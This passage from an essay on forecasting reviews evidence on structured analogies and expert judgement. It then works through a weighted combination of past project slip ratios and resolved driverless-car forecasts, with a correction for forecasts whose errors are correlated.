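Most forecasters who argue from past cases do it informally, recalling one or two and judging by feel. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a stricter procedure. Each expert lists as many similar past situations as possible, rates how similar each is to the new situation, and matches each one's result to a possible outcome of the new situation. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, for instance by taking the outcome matched to the most similar case, so the expert can't adjust it to fit a hunch.

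In the test, experts predicted what the parties to eight real conflicts would decide. Experts using their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies, 46% of forecasts were right. That rose to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not make the forecasts more accurate.

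That last group was self-selected. Experts with two good analogies and direct experience may have known more about the conflict to begin with, or may have faced easier conflicts, so the 60% cannot be credited entirely to the procedure.

Expertise alone helped very little in a related experiment. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from experts and 169 from novices about eight conflicts, and neither group did much better than guessing. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, the experts were right in 28% of the 68 forecasts they felt sure about and 41% of the 35 they doubted. With so few forecasts the gap could be luck, but these results give no reason to trust a forecaster for sounding certain.

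An experiment on forecasting a large engineering project is a closer comparison for driverless cars. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised account of a past European space mission and asked what share of its five scientific objectives it would achieve. The students chose from five ranges, so a random guess had a 20% chance of being right.

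Fifty-three students spent five minutes making a forecast without help, and 22.64% picked the right range. Two days later, 45 of them spent 15 minutes recalling similar projects and making a new forecast, and 27.27% were right. A week after the first task, eight groups of six or seven students pooled their analogies over an evening, and 57.14% of the groups were right.

These percentages are based on very small numbers. The first two match 12 correct students out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so analogies may not have produced any extra correct answers. The groups' figure matches four out of seven. The groups also had hours instead of minutes and were seeing the question for the third time, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of analogies from that of time and practice. The apparent benefit of teamwork also conflicts with Green and Armstrong's result.

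The results of even a strict procedure depend on how the forecaster describes the problem. Green and Armstrong applied their procedure to climate change and defined the target as "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". A search for past alarms will turn up many false ones, just as a search for overhyped technologies will turn up fusion and Concorde. Someone who describes driverless cars as "a job people do that a machine is learning" will get a different list of past projects.

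Structured analogies probably produce better forecasts than hunches, but the best evidence for this comes from experiments in which people predicted how conflicts would end. The participants did not have to predict the year a technology would arrive.

### A worked example

Once some driverless-car forecasts have resolved, a forecaster can combine them with the older cases, giving each record a weight that depends on how much its results vary. Suppose, for illustration, that the old projects have a median slip ratio of 2.5 and that the resolved driverless-car forecasts average 1.6.

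The calculation uses logarithms of the ratios because it treats lateness as a multiple of the forecast time. On that scale, a project that takes twice its forecast time and one that takes half are equally far off. Their logarithms, 0.69 and −0.69, average to zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1, whereas the plain average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25.

Let the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithms) be 0.6 for the old projects. About two-thirds of them then lie within a factor of 1.8 of the median, between 1.4 and 4.6. Let the spread for the car forecasts be 0.5, which puts two-thirds of them between about 1.0 and 2.6. Each source gets a weight of 1 ÷ spread², so that a scattered record counts for less. After one car forecast has resolved, the steps are:

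1. Take logarithms: ln 2.5 = 0.916 and ln 1.6 = 0.470.
2. Find the weights: 1 ÷ 0.6² = 2.78 for the old projects and 1 ÷ 0.5² = 4 for the car forecast.
3. Average them: (2.78 × 0.916 + 4 × 0.470) ÷ (2.78 + 4) = 0.653.
4. Convert back: e^0.653 = 1.92.

With four resolved forecasts that still average 1.6, the cars' weight rises to 16 and the answer falls to 1.71.

| Resolved car forecasts | Share of weight on old projects | Combined slip ratio | Five years becomes |
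|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.50 | 12.5 years |
| 1 | 41% | 1.92 | 9.6 years |
| 4 | 15% | 1.71 | 8.5 years |
| 10 | 6% | 1.65 | 8.2 years |

In 2016, hardly any driverless-car forecasts had come due, so a forecaster with these figures had only the old projects to go on. A single result from driverless cars, once available, outweighs all of those projects.

Critics who think fusion is a poor guide to driving can use the same calculation but give the old projects a wider spread. Doubling the spread to 1.2 cuts those projects' weight to a quarter, and the combined ratio after one car forecast is 1.71. A sceptic who uses a spread of 0.6 reaches the same ratio after four car forecasts. Their estimates differ a good deal at first but converge as results come in.

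The range around the answer narrows much less. After four forecasts the typical ratio is fairly well known, but individual forecasts still scatter around it. Allowing for that scatter and the remaining uncertainty about the ratio, there is about a two-thirds chance that a project promised in five years will take between 5 and 15.

The calculation also has to separate forecasts of services in particular cities from the bolder forecasts of driverless cars everywhere. The figure of 1.6 suits the city services, and it leaves out forecasts that are still pending. No forecast of driverless cars everywhere has come true yet, so the old projects and Litman's car features keep their full weight in judging those forecasts.

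People also learn from their misses. Litman recounts that Chris Urmson, who led Google's car project, predicted in 2015 that his son would never need a driving licence. In 2019, the year the boy would reach driving age, Urmson predicted hundreds or perhaps thousands of self-driving vehicles on the road within five years. Waymo alone had several hundred by 2024. Lengthening the timeline of his second forecast because the first had failed would have made it less accurate.

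### Forecasts that fail together

The calculation counts each car forecast as separate evidence, but many of them share a cause. Christiano's bets all depended on much the same event, so losing a dozen of them taught him about as much as losing one. Executives who named dates around 2020 had seen the same demonstrations, watched the same rivals and sought money from the same investors. When rare situations on the road proved harder than expected, they were all late. Most of the forecasts that eventually came true did so through one company, Waymo.

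A correction for this replaces the number of forecasts, *n*, with a smaller effective number:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two forecasts' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always miss by the same factor. With ρ at 0.5, four forecasts count as 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6. The old projects then keep 30% of the weight instead of 15%, and the combined ratio is 1.83 instead of 1.71. More forecasts of the same kind would barely help. At that correlation the effective number can never exceed two, and the combined ratio stays near 1.8 even after a thousand forecasts. A result from a different source, such as Baidu's service in Wuhan, is worth more than another date from an American executive.

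The same correction applies to the old cases. The fusion forecasts of 1955, 1967 and 1980 all ran into the same trouble with plasma, so treating them as three projects would count one difficulty three times. If fusion counts once, alongside the Shuttle and Concorde, the sceptics have three main examples, which is too few to measure a spread. The 0.6 used to set their weight would therefore be a guess.
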